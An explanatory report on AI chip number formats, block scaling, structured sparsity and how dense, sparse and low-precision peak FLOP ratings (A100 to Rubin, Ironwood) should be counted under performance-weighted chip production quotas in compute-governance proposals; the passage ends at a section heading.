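# Low-precision formats, sparsity and inflated peak FLOP ratings of AI chips, and how a chip quota should count them

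## Number formats, peak ratings and chip quotas

AI chips are designed to multiply large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in training and running a neural network. Chipmakers rate them in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication. Current chips reach several petaFLOP/s (PF), and one PF is 10^15 FLOP/s. A chip's speed depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number it multiplies. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact, so chipmakers publish a separate rating for each number format.

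The ratings matter to policy because some proposals for slowing AI development would limit how many chips the world produces. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments allot production quotas to their chipmakers, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled substances. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and identifies two with production caps: this one and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

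If a quota capped only the number of chips, makers could fill it with the fastest chips they can build. A performance-weighted quota closes that loophole by counting each chip by its computing capacity. If the industry makes n₁ chips with weight w₁, n₂ chips with weight w₂, and so on, production must satisfy n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … ≤ Q, where Q is the quota. The United States already applies a cap of this kind to exports. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security opened the way for licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), applicants must certify that the total processing performance (TPP, a measure that multiplies speed by bit width) exported to China and Macau is less than half of what US customers receive. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, converted that limit into nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents,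 counting AMD's MI325X as well as the H200.

A chip quota needs one performance rating per chip, but makers publish several. Nvidia's specification table for Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell chips, gives 4 PF in BF16, a 16-bit format long commonly used to train large models. The rating is 17.5 PF in FP8, an 8-bit format, and 35 PF in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. Counting the multiplications the chip skips because a number is zero (sparsity) raises the NVFP4 rating to 50 PF, 12.5 times the BF16 rating. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using compute density, memory bandwidth or benchmark results to decide which chips fall under a quota, but their section on quotas doesn't specify a bit width.

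Raising a quota to a larger number would not fully offset a switch to counting 4-bit operations, because some chips gain more than others from narrow formats. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from Nvidia, puts the 4-bit speed of the GB200, a Blackwell product, at 4 times its BF16 speed, and that of the later GB300 at 6 times. The ratio for Rubin is 8.75. Switching the count from BF16 to dense NVFP4 therefore makes one Rubin count for about 2.2 times as much relative to a GB200 as it did before, which would matter to a country or company with mostly Rubins.

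### The parts of a floating-point number

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, a group of exponent bits picks a power of two, and the mantissa bits hold the digits after the point:

value = ± 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − bias)

The bias is a fixed offset that allows negative powers. The 1 before the point is implied, not stored. When all the exponent bits are zero, the implied digit is 0 instead, so that the format can represent zero and a few very small values.

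A format's exponent bits set its range, the span between the smallest and largest values it can hold. Its mantissa bits set how closely neighbouring values lie. Engineers use "precision" to mean either this spacing or the format's total bit width. The format's name often gives the number of each kind of bit. E4M3, for example, has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, plus a sign bit.

| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Largest value | Steps between 1 and 2 | Worst rounding error* |
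|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 1,024 | 0.05% |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3 × 10^38 | 128 | 0.4% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 4 | 11% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 8 | 6% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 2 | 20% |

*For values from the smallest with an implied 1 up to the largest.

BF16 keeps the eight exponent bits of ordinary 32-bit floating point (FP32), and so its range, but cuts the mantissa from 23 bits to 7. Wang and Kanwar (2019) explain in *BFloat16* that Google designed the format for its own chips and chose this split because it had found neural networks much more sensitive to exponent size than to mantissa size.

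An eight-bit format has fewer bits to divide between range and precision. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), a joint proposal from Nvidia, Arm and Intel, recommends the E4M3 layout for weights and activations (the model's learned numbers and the values that pass between its layers) and the E5M2 layout, which has a wider range, for gradients (the corrections that training computes). Because E4M3's range is so narrow, the proposal omits its codes for infinity, which raises the largest value from 240 to 448.

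FP4 has only sixteen bit patterns, which encode 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

### One scale for a block of numbers

The largest FP4 value is only twelve times the smallest one above zero, and the numbers inside a network span a much wider range. To fit the format, a group of numbers is therefore divided by a common scale factor, rounded, and multiplied by the same factor afterwards. Even FP8 needs this scaling. When Micikevicius and colleagues converted most of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model to FP8 with one common exponent setting instead of a separate scale for each tensor (an array of numbers in the network), its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 10.19 to 12.59.

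One scale per tensor is too coarse for FP4, so the formats in use give each small block of numbers its own scale. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat et al., 2023), a standard by engineers from Microsoft, AMD, Nvidia and four other companies, defines MXFP4, in which 32 FP4 numbers share one 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 with an E4M3 scale, which can take values between the powers of two, and adds one FP32 scale for the whole tensor.

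For a block of six numbers whose largest value is 1.20, the NVFP4 rule divides that value by 6, the top of the FP4 grid, which gives a scale of 0.2 (ignoring the rounding of the scale itself). The MX rule, as stated in *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), takes the largest power of two no greater than 1.20, which is 1, and divides it by 4, which gives a scale of 0.25.

| Original | Divided by 0.2 | Nearest FP4 value | Restored | Error | Restored with scale 0.25 | Error |
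|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 6.00 | 6 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| 0.98 | 4.90 | 4 | 0.80 | −0.18 | 1.00 | +0.02 |
| −0.75 | −3.75 | −4 | −0.80 | −0.05 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 1.65 | 1.5 | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.375 | +0.045 |
| 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.10 | +0.04 | 0 | −0.06 |
| −0.02 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | +0.02 | 0 | +0.02 |

The errors are large. With the scale of 0.2, the value 0.98 loses 18% because the grid has nothing between 4 and 6, while 0.06 grows by two thirds and −0.02 becomes zero. The total error is nearly the same under both scales (0.32 against 0.345), but the power-of-two scale reduces the largest number in the block, 1.20, by a sixth. Dividing 1.20 by 0.25 gives 4.8, which rounds to 4, so the top of the grid is unused. A block maximum of 1.9 would become 7.6, which is beyond the end of the grid, and would be decoded as 1.5. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* puts the wasted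 range at a factor of up to 1.5 for MXFP4 and at a few percent for NVFP4.

The scales also take up space. *MXCode* (2026) counts 4.5 bits per number for NVFP4, and the same formula gives 4.25 for MXFP4 (an 8-bit scale shared by 32 numbers). The formats are still changing. Version 1.1.0 of the MX standard came out in October 2026, and *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies a variant that extends the scale's range with its otherwise unused sign bit. If a quota names one 4-bit format, the industry may be using another a few years later.

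### From multiply-accumulate steps to a peak rating

To compute each entry of a matrix product, a chip multiplies a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, entry by entry, and adds each product to a running total. Each such step is called a multiply-accumulate and counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 4,096³ steps, or about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP. A Rubin chip would need 34 microseconds for this at its full BF16 rating and about 4 microseconds at its dense NVFP4 rating.

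The multiplication and addition in each step usually run at different precisions. On Google's chips, Wang and Kanwar write, the multiplication takes BF16 inputs and the running total is kept in FP32. Blackwell chips take 4-bit inputs, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. They compute a partial sum over each block, multiply it by the block scales, and add the partial sums at higher precision to produce an FP32 result. A "4-bit" rating thus describes the inputs, and half of the operations it counts are additions that use more bits. The MX standard leaves the internal precision of these sums open, as *Simulation of Custom-Precision OCP MX Block Floating-Point Formats and Arithmetic* (2026) points out, so chipmakers can choose it, and two chips with equal MXFP4 ratings may compute with different accuracy.

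A peak rate is the highest speed a chip could reach in theory, and it follows from the design:

peak rate = 2 × multiply-accumulate steps per clock tick × clock ticks per second

Each core of Google's second-generation TPU has a grid of 128 by 128 multiply-accumulate units, according to Hot Chips' *Cloud TPU Codesign* (2019). It therefore completes 16,384 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle, or 32,768 operations, since each one is a multiplication and an addition. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, gives the speed of a core as 22.5 trillion operations per second. Dividing that speed by 32,768 implies a clock of about 0.69 GHz.

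Bit width affects a chip's peak rating by changing how many operations each core completes per clock tick. Rubin has 896 tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. Dividing the dense ratings by that number gives about 4.5 trillion operations per second per core in BF16 and 39 trillion in NVFP4. If the clock speed is the same for both formats, each core must complete nearly nine times as many operations per tick in NVFP4.

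A chip's dense rate is its peak speed when it carries out every multiplication. Its sparse rate is the higher peak that the maker claims by also counting the operations the chip skips because they involve zeros. Rubin's 50 PF is a sparse rate. The delivered rate is the chip's speed on a real workload, where it also waits for data and for other chips. Utilisation is the delivered rate as a share of the peak. Scher and colleagues, for instance, assume 50% utilisation in FP8 when they estimate the cost of training runs.

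### Why narrow arithmetic is cheap

A circuit that multiplies two floating-point numbers adds their exponents, combines their signs and multiplies their mantissas. Multiplying the mantissas takes the most circuitry. Long multiplication pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the number of digits. Wang and Kanwar write that the physical size of a multiplier scales with the square of the mantissa width. They put a BF16 multiplier at about half the size of an FP16 one and an eighth of the size of an FP32 one. WikiChip includes the implied leading 1 and gives squares of 576 for FP32 (24 digits), 121 for FP16 (11 digits) and 64 for BF16 (8 digits). The same calculation gives 16 for E4M3 and 4 for FP4.

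By that rule alone, sixteen FP4 multipliers would fit in the space of one BF16 multiplier. Nvidia's ratings rise by only 4 to 8.75 times, probably in part because multipliers are only part of the circuit. *MIAO* (2026) modelled a 16-by-16 array working on 8-bit MX numbers and varied only the width of the running total. Cutting the total's mantissa from 7 bits to 5 reduced the array's area by 12.7% and its energy use by 13.9%, whereas cutting three bits from the exponent saved 2.6% and 0.9%. The adders therefore take up a real share of the silicon, and narrower inputs alone do not shrink them.

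The rule also doesn't determine how much faster a chip runs in FP8 than in BF16. Under the rule, an FP8 multiplier is a quarter of the size of a BF16 one in every generation, but the GB200 is twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16 and Rubin is more than four times as fast. The difference seems to come from chipmakers' decisions about how to divide silicon between formats. This is a problem for a quota counted in BF16 operations, because it would reward chipmakers for holding BF16 speed down and using the silicon for narrower formats.

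Lower precision also reduces data movement, but less steeply, because traffic falls in proportion to the number of bits. Nvidia gives Rubin's memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second, enough to fetch 9.6 trillion BF16 numbers each second or about 34 trillion NVFP4 numbers with their block scales. NVFP4 therefore lets the chip fetch 3.6 times as many numbers, while its dense rating is 8.75 times as high as for BF16. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the chip has to use each number it fetches in about 420 operations in BF16 and more than 1,000 in NVFP4. Work that reuses numbers less often is limited by memory bandwidth, and switching from BF16 to NVFP4 can speed it up by at most 3.6 times.

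## Nvidia's ratings from the A100 to Rubin

Nvidia's main data-centre chips since 2020 are the A100, the H100, the B200 and B300 (both from the Blackwell generation) and Rubin. The table gives each chip's peak ratings in PF. INT8, in the last column, is an 8-bit whole-number format that was common in inference before chips supported FP8.

| Chip | Compute dies | Dense BF16 | Dense FP8 | Dense FP4 | Sparse headline | Dense INT8* |
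|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 1 | 0.312 | none | none | 0.624 (BF16) | 0.624 |
| H100 (2022) | 1 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 3.96 (FP8) | 1.98 |
| B200 (2024) | 2 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 18 (FP4) | 4.5 |
| B300 (2025) | 2 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 18 (FP4) | about 0.19 |
| Rubin (2026) | 2 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 50 (FP4) | 0.25 |

*In 10^15 integer operations per second.

The A100 figures come from a data sheet by Nvidia (2021) and the H100 figures from Nvidia's product page. For the B200 and B300, Nvidia publishes totals for HGX, its eight-chip server board, so the table shows one-eighth of each total. Blackwell chips in the larger GB200 and GB300 racks are rated about 11% higher, with the same ratios between floating-point formats. Nvidia still labels the Rubin figures preliminary.

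A die is a single piece of silicon. The H100 has one die, about as large as chipmaking equipment can print. Later products join two dies in one package that software treats as one chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* lists a four-die version of Rubin for 2027, rated at 100 PF in FP4. A cap on the number of chips would count that package as one chip.

### What the footnotes change

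Nvidia has changed the way it presents sparsity several times. The A100 data sheet lists dense and sparse rates side by side, with an asterisk marking the sparse ones as "With sparsity". The H100 product page lists only the starred sparse rates, such as 1.979 PF for BF16. The note that these rates are halved without sparsity appears only on the data sheet. For Blackwell, Nvidia prints both rates for FP4 but only the sparse rate for FP8 and BF16. For Rubin, the FP8 and BF16 rates and the FP4 training rate are dense, and only the FP4 inference rate is sparse.

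These changes make it easy to misread the server tables. In BF16, Nvidia gives a sparse figure of 36 PF for a board of eight B200s and a dense figure of 32 PF for a board of eight Rubins. The B200 board's dense figure is 18 PF, so dense speed rose by 78% from B200 to Rubin. A reader who compared the listed figures directly would conclude that it fell by a ninth.

Nvidia's own comparisons also mix dense and sparse rates. In its technical overview of the Rubin platform, Nvidia puts FP4 inference at 10 PF for Blackwell and 50 PF for Rubin and advertises a gain of up to 5 times. The Blackwell figure is dense and the Rubin figure is sparse. Rubin's gain is 3.5 times if both rates are dense and 2.5 times if both are sparse. The projected tenfold gain in token output on the HGX page also compares sparse FP4 on Rubin with dense FP4 on the B200, according to Nvidia's caption.

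### Where the factor of 80 comes from

From the A100's 0.624 PF to Rubin's 50 PF, the headline rating grew by a factor of 80. Each headline is the product of three numbers:

headline = dense BF16 rate × speed-up from the narrower format × speed-up claimed for sparsity

For the A100 this gives 0.312 × 1 × 2 = 0.624 PF, where the second factor is 1 because the headline format is BF16. For Rubin it gives 4 × 8.75 × 1.43 = 50 PF. Dividing each factor by its value for the previous chip shows how much that factor contributed to the growth.

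| Step | Headline growth | Dense BF16 | Format | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2 | 1 |
| H100 to B200 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |
| B200 to B300 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| B300 to Rubin | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.46 | 1.07 |
| A100 to Rubin | 80 | 12.8 | 8.75 | 0.71 |

Dense BF16 speed therefore accounts for a factor of about 13. The remaining factor of 6.25 is the product of 8.75 from the format and 0.71 from sparsity. Sparsity reduced the growth because Nvidia claimed a doubling from it on the A100 but only a factor of 1.43 on Rubin, for reasons the next section explains. If Nvidia had still claimed a doubling, Rubin's headline rating would be 70 PF, 112 times the A100's.

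Part of the 13-fold BF16 gain comes from using more dies. Per die, Rubin is 6.4 times as fast as the A100. The clearest example is the B200, which has 2.3 times the BF16 speed of the H100 but twice as many dies, a gain of only 14% per die. The H100 improved much more on the A100. Nvidia attributes a doubling to faster tensor cores in each of the chip's processing blocks, and the remaining factor of about 1.6 to more blocks and higher clock speeds. Memory bandwidth grew more slowly than any of the arithmetic ratings in the table except INT8, from 2 terabytes per second on the larger A100 to 19.2 on Rubin, a factor of about 9.

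The factor of 80 also depends on starting from a 16-bit rating. The A100 could multiply 4-bit whole numbers, which Nvidia rated at 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second with sparsity in another version of the A100 data sheet, though the June 2021 version omits this figure. From that 4-bit rating, the headline rating grew only 20-fold.

Comparing dense rates at a constant bit width removes both the change of format and the change in sparsity claims:

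- At 16 bits, speed rose from 0.312 to 4 PF, or 13-fold.
- At 8 bits, it rose from 0.624 (INT8) to 17.5 PF (FP8), or 28-fold.
- At 4 bits, it rose from 1.248 (4-bit integers) to 35 PF (FP4), also 28-fold.

Integer and floating-point formats are not interchangeable, so the 8-bit and 4-bit comparisons are rough. They still show that relabeling doesn't account for all the growth in ratings. The speed of Nvidia's chips increased about twice as much at narrow arithmetic as at 16-bit.

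### The ratio between formats

Halving the bit width from BF16 to FP8 doubles the speed on both the H100 and the B200. On the B200, halving it again to FP4 doubles the speed again, to 4 times the BF16 rate. Speed multiplied by bit width is therefore the same in all these formats on a given chip, so a measure like TPP gives the same value whichever format the regulator picks. This doubling arises naturally if the wiring that feeds the multipliers carries a fixed number of bits per clock tick, because twice as many half-width numbers fit.

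The B300 broke the pattern, with an FP4 rate 6 times its BF16 rate, because Nvidia raised dense FP4 speed by half and left FP8 and BF16 unchanged. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* likewise reports gains over the GB200 only in FP4 and memory. The INT8 rate fell to about 1/24 of the B200's, and the rate in FP64, the 64-bit format used in scientific computing, fell from 37 trillion operations per second to little more than 1 trillion. Nvidia probably cut the silicon for those formats to make room for more FP4 hardware.

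Rubin widened the gap between FP4 and BF16 speed further, to a factor of 8.75. Nvidia says Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 1.6 times Blackwell's 208 billion. BF16 speed also rose by a factor of 1.6 from the GB200's 2.5 PF, while FP8 and FP4 speed rose by a factor of 3.5. Tom's Hardware reports that one reason is that Rubin's tensor cores process twice as much of each row and column at a time, so they need half as many passes to finish a matrix product. Since BF16 speed only kept pace with the number of transistors, this doubling seems to benefit only the narrower formats.

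Rubin's INT8 rate remained low, at 250 trillion operations per second. That is 40% of the A100's rate and about a seventieth of Rubin's own FP8 rate, although both formats use 8 bits. FP64 recovered to 33 trillion, so Nvidia can restore a format it has cut when customers want it. A quota rule that measured chips by their INT8 rate would rate a Rubin below the A100, which is six years older. A rule based on another format could have the same problem if Nvidia cut that format's rate.

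A format can also remain usable after losing its dedicated circuits. Nvidia rates Rubin at 200 trillion FP64 operations per second for matrix multiplication, six times its general FP64 rate. The chip reaches the higher rate by emulation, which means running several passes on lower-precision units and combining the results.

In principle, the same trick works for BF16. A BF16 number has eight significant binary digits and an E4M3 number has four, so software could split each BF16 number into two halves and replace one BF16 multiplication with four in FP8. Rubin's FP8 rate divided by four is 4.4 PF, slightly above its native BF16 rate. Real performance would be lower because this estimate ignores the extra work of splitting the numbers and FP8's narrower range. Still, if a manufacturer cut BF16 circuits to fit more chips under a BF16 quota, its customers might recover much of the lost capability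 by using FP8.

### Dally's account of a thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has published his own estimate of how much number formats contributed over a longer period. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, showed the inference speed of a single Nvidia chip rising from 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X in 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100. Nvidia calls this trend Huang's Law, after its chief executive. Dally split the gain into four factors:

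| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Number formats (from FP32 to FP16 and INT8) | about 16 |
| Complex instructions | about 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process (from 28 to 5 nanometres) | about 2.5 |
| Sparsity | about 2 |

The factors multiply to 1,000. According to StatNano (2023), Dally told the conference that better number representation had brought the biggest gain.

"Complex instructions" are commands that make the chip do more arithmetic at once. According to Dally's slides, fetching and decoding an instruction and loading its inputs takes about 30 picojoules. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so this overhead uses 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices has the same overhead but uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic.

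The thousandfold gain compares rates at different precisions. The vertical axis of Dally's chart is labeled INT8, but the K20X figure is an FP32 rate and the H100 figure is an 8-bit rate with sparsity. Without the factors for number formats and sparsity, the gain is about 31-fold.

The share of the gain credited to number formats depends on the accounting. The Next Platform, a trade publication, divided the same thousandfold gain into 4 for precision, 2.5 for process and clock speed, and 100 for architecture. Its factor of 4 is the reduction in bits, from 32 to 8. Dally's factor of 16 is the square of 4, which fits the rule that a multiplier's area grows with the square of its bit width. His slides roughly support this rule. In a 45-nanometre process, a 32-bit integer multiplier occupies 3,495 square micrometres and an 8-bit one 282, about a twelfth as much. The two breakdowns are consistent,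 because The Next Platform's 100 for architecture equals Dally's 12.5 for instructions times his 2 for sparsity times the remaining factor of 4 from precision.

The slides also confirm that adders take up a significant share of the silicon. In the same process, a 16-bit floating-point adder occupies 1,360 square micrometres, not much less than the 1,640 of a 16-bit floating-point multiplier.

Dally expected formats to keep changing, and one of his proposals, a logarithmic format, would complicate any rule that counts multiplications. The chip would store the logarithm of each number and multiply two numbers by adding their logarithms, so its main arithmetic units would have no multiplier circuits. A quota would have to count the products the chip computes, regardless of the circuit used. Dally gives the worst rounding error of a 4-bit logarithmic format as 9%, against 13% for a comparable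 floating-point format and 33% for 4-bit integers.

### Ironwood and El Capitan

Google made a widely reported comparison across precisions when it introduced Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU. Google's *Ironwood* (2025) put the speed of a 9,216-chip pod at 42.5 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 1,000 PF). Google called this more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, the world's largest supercomputer, which it rated at 1.7 exaFLOP/s.

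As Data Center Dynamics pointed out, the Ironwood figure is in FP8 and the El Capitan figure is in FP64. Google left both formats out of its sentence. Ironwood's figure is also a theoretical peak, the chip's rating multiplied by the number of chips, while El Capitan's is a measured speed on High Performance Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large system of equations.

El Capitan's processors support narrow formats too. TechRadar reported that the analyst Timothy Prickett Morgan calculated the machine's peak as 87.36 exaFLOP/s in FP8, or 2.05 times the Ironwood pod's. He found the same ratio in FP16. When both machines are rated in the same format and in the same way, Google's pod has about half of El Capitan's peak instead of a 24-fold lead. El Capitan's two figures, 87.36 and 1.742 exaFLOP/s, differ by a factor of 50, which is more than any of the gaps between a Rubin chip's BF16 and FP4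 ratings. Prickett Morgan's comparison also uses peaks, so it does not show which machine would train a language model faster.

The choice of format affects comparisons even between two generations of Google's chips. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* lists the largest pod of the earlier TPU v5p at 4.11 exaFLOP/s in BF16 and 8.22 × 10^18 operations per second in INT8. Ironwood's FP8 rating is about 10 times the BF16 figure and 5 times the INT8 figure.

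Nvidia's advertised 50-fold gain of the GB300 over its H100 generation is the product of a tenfold gain in tokens per second per user and a fivefold gain in tokens per second per megawatt. This product is not a ratio of computing speeds, so it cannot serve as a weight for either chip. In the underlying projection, DeepSeek R1 also runs in FP4 on the GB300 but in FP8 on the H100, with different serving software.

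### The makers' defence

Chipmakers reply that customers do use the narrow formats. In its overview of Rubin, Nvidia argues that building FP4 into both hardware and software produces real gains in throughput with no loss of model accuracy. The H100 has no FP4 hardware, so a customer choosing between an H100 and a Blackwell chip may be choosing between serving a model in FP8 and serving it in FP4. Comparing each chip in its fastest usable format then reflects that choice, provided that the model's answers stay equally good. This reasoning does not justify Nvidia's comparisons of sparse rates with dense ones, or Google's comparison with El Capitan, which can compute in FP8.

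Nvidia also argues that buyers should look at cost per token instead of peak speed. Its H100 page cites SemiAnalysis benchmarks from April 2026, in which serving OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b cost about $0.09 per million tokens on an H100 and $0.02 on a B200. The H100 cost about 4.5 times as much per token, although the B200's dense BF16 speed is only 2.3 times as high. The B200's narrower format probably accounts for some of the difference, and the software may too, since the two chips ran different serving programs.

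A higher FP4 rating does not always lower the cost per token. In a later comparison with Google's Ironwood, SemiAnalysis put the cost per million tokens at $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300, at 100 tokens per second for each user. The B300's tokens cost 24% more, even though its dense FP4 rating is 50% higher. These costs also depend on chip prices, so they don't show how the chips' delivered speeds compare.

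## Structured sparsity from the A100 to Rubin

Nvidia's sparse ratings depend on 2:4 structured sparsity, a pattern it introduced with the A100. In every group of four neighbouring weights, at least two must be zero, so the chip can store the other two and skip half of the multiplications. Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues described the design for Nvidia in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

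Researchers already knew that many networks work well with most of their weights deleted. Mishra and colleagues cite one case of nearly 13-fold pruning with no loss of accuracy. But the zeros in such networks fall in irregular places, so chips that multiply whole blocks of numbers gain little from them. Storing exactly two values per group makes the location of the next value and the amount of work per group predictable.

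### One group of four

Suppose that four neighbouring weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.7, and that the activations they multiply are 2, 3, 1 and 4. A dense multiplication gives:

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.1

The sparse version takes four steps:

1. Before deployment, the developer sets the two smallest weights, −0.1 and 0.2, to zero.
2. Software stores 0.9 and −0.7, each with a two-bit index for its position in the group (0 and 3, counting from 0).
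3. The chip uses the indices to select the matching activations, 2 and 4.
4. It computes 0.9 × 2 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.0.

The error is small here because the activations multiplied by the deleted weights were small. If the second activation were 30 instead of 3, the dense result would be −3.8 and the sparse result would still be −1.0.

For each group, the dense calculation takes four multiply-accumulate steps, or eight operations, and the sparse one takes half as many. The chip therefore finishes the group in half the time, but its sparse rating still counts all eight operations. An A100 at its peak performs 312 trillion BF16 operations per second in either mode. Its sparse rating of 624 trillion also includes the 312 trillion it skips each second.

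Sparsity saves less memory than arithmetic because the indices also take up space. Four 16-bit weights shrink from 64 bits to 36, and four 8-bit weights from 32 bits to 20. Four 4-bit weights would shrink only from 16 bits to 12. Work limited by the speed of fetching weights can therefore run at most 1.8, 1.6 and 1.3 times as fast, respectively.

### The prune-and-retrain recipe

Mishra and colleagues' recipe starts with a normally trained network. The developer deletes the two smallest weights in each group, then repeats the whole training run from the surviving weights while holding the deleted ones at zero. The paper reports that this maintained accuracy on a wide range of tasks and network designs, with no change to the training settings. Some networks designed to be small needed an extra step of reordering the columns of a weight matrix so that fewer large weights shared a group.

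The recipe roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Mishra and colleagues argued that developers would save enough computation while the model was in service to make up for this. On the A100, large 8-bit matrix products ran nearly twice as fast with sparsity, but smaller ones sped up less.

Repeating a full training run costs much more for a large language model than it did for the networks of 2021, so later work has tried pruning with little or no retraining.

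### Accuracy in large language models

In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) pruned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The table shows its perplexity and the share it solved of 250 problems sampled from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Version | Perplexity | GSM8K solved |
|---|---|---|
| FP8, dense | 6.36 | 55% |
| FP8, 2:4, no retraining | 17.82 | 3% |
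| FP8, 2:4, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 31% |
| FP8, 2:4, retrained on 13 billion tokens | 8.19 | 63% |
| NVFP4, dense | 6.98 | 46% |
| NVFP4, sparse pairs, no retraining | 108.83 | 2% |
| NVFP4, sparse pairs, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 10.22 | 13% |

The version retrained on 13 billion tokens is Sparse-Llama, an earlier open release. Its GSM8K score is higher than the dense model's, but the difference is within the test's margin of error. Retraining on 1 billion tokens brought perplexity almost as low, but the model solved only half as many problems, a gap that perplexity alone would not reveal. The two runs also used different training data, so the number of tokens may not explain the whole difference.

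The "sparse pairs" rows use a different pattern, which Blackwell chips require for 4-bit numbers. Each group of eight is divided into four adjacent pairs, and two are kept. This halves the space that the indices need, but a large weight often has a small neighbour, so pruning by pairs keeps some small weights and removes some large ones. Models retrained for ordinary 2:4 sparsity can't use the pattern. When Qin converted Sparse-Llama to pairs, it lost a third of its remaining weights, which ruined the model.

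Larger models have fared better with some pruning methods. Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026), in *SpenseGPT*, pruned Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They applied 2:4 sparsity only to its feed-forward layers (those between the attention steps) and did not retrain it. With SparseGPT, a method that adjusts the surviving weights to compensate, the average score on four benchmarks fell from 71.7 to 60.3. With Wanda, a simpler method, it fell to 19.0. *SlideSparse*, a paper from Microsoft researchers, reports that 2:4 pruning reduced Qwen3's reasoning accuracy from 54% to 15%.

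Lee and colleagues recovered most of the loss by keeping half of each feed-forward matrix dense, and the resulting model scored 70.8. Such a model can't reach the sparse rating even in theory, because running half of a matrix product at double speed makes the whole product only 1.33 times as fast.

### Speed on real layers

Qin timed a language model's main matrix products on three Nvidia chips. Adding 2:4 sparsity to FP8 made the products run 1.42 times as fast on an H100, 1.65 times as fast on an L40S and 1.33 times as fast on an RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell workstation chip. On the RTX PRO 6000, they ran 1.40 times as fast with the sparse-pairs pattern as with dense NVFP4.

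The gain for a whole model is smaller, because attention and other steps stay dense. On an H100, Sparse-Llama in FP8 processed prompts 27% faster than the dense model and generated text 16% to 18% faster. In BF16, with the same serving program, sparsity didn't speed up prompt processing. On Nvidia's B200, Lee and colleagues measured a speed-up of up to 2 times for very large matrix products, but some small ones ran slower than the dense versions. The team's partly dense models generated text up to 1.2 times as fast.

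A developer who wants more speed can also switch to a narrower format. Sparsity and FP8 each double the H100's dense BF16 rating, but in Qin's measurements, sparse 16-bit matrix products ran at only 74% of the speed of dense FP8 products, and their errors were 5 to 16 times as large.

Each extra bit halves rounding error but can't restore a deleted weight. Qin calculates that 2:4 pruning of normally distributed numbers removes 13% of their sum of squares. This causes an error of about 36% (the square root of 0.13), however precisely the chip stores the remaining numbers. An ordinary 5-bit integer format uses the same memory as 2:4 with 8-bit integers and has an error of 5.5%. Sparsity is therefore worth considering mainly when a chip supports no narrower format.

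Qin's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its end-to-end test covers one small model. But Qin published the code, and Lee and colleagues also found whole-model gains far below a doubling.

### Sparsity during pretraining

A sparse weight matrix helps less in training than in inference. For each layer, training computes one matrix product for the output and two more for the gradients. Only one of the two matrices in a product can be sparse, and its groups of four must run along the dimension the chip sums over. The weights appear in the output product and in one of the gradient products, but that gradient product sums over the weights' other dimension, where the pattern usually doesn't hold.

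If the three products take equal time and sparsity halves the time for only the first, the training step becomes 1.2 times as fast. A pattern that held in both directions would raise the speedup to 1.5 times. Both figures exclude overhead. The weights also change throughout training, so the developer must either fix the positions of the zeros early or keep choosing new ones.

Researchers are working on alternatives. Qin cites a 2025 paper by Haziza and colleagues that applies 2:4 sparsity to activations during training and inference, and one by Frantar and colleagues that extends scaling laws for pretraining to sparse and quantized models. Neither shows that a developer of leading models has adopted the method.

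### Who uses it

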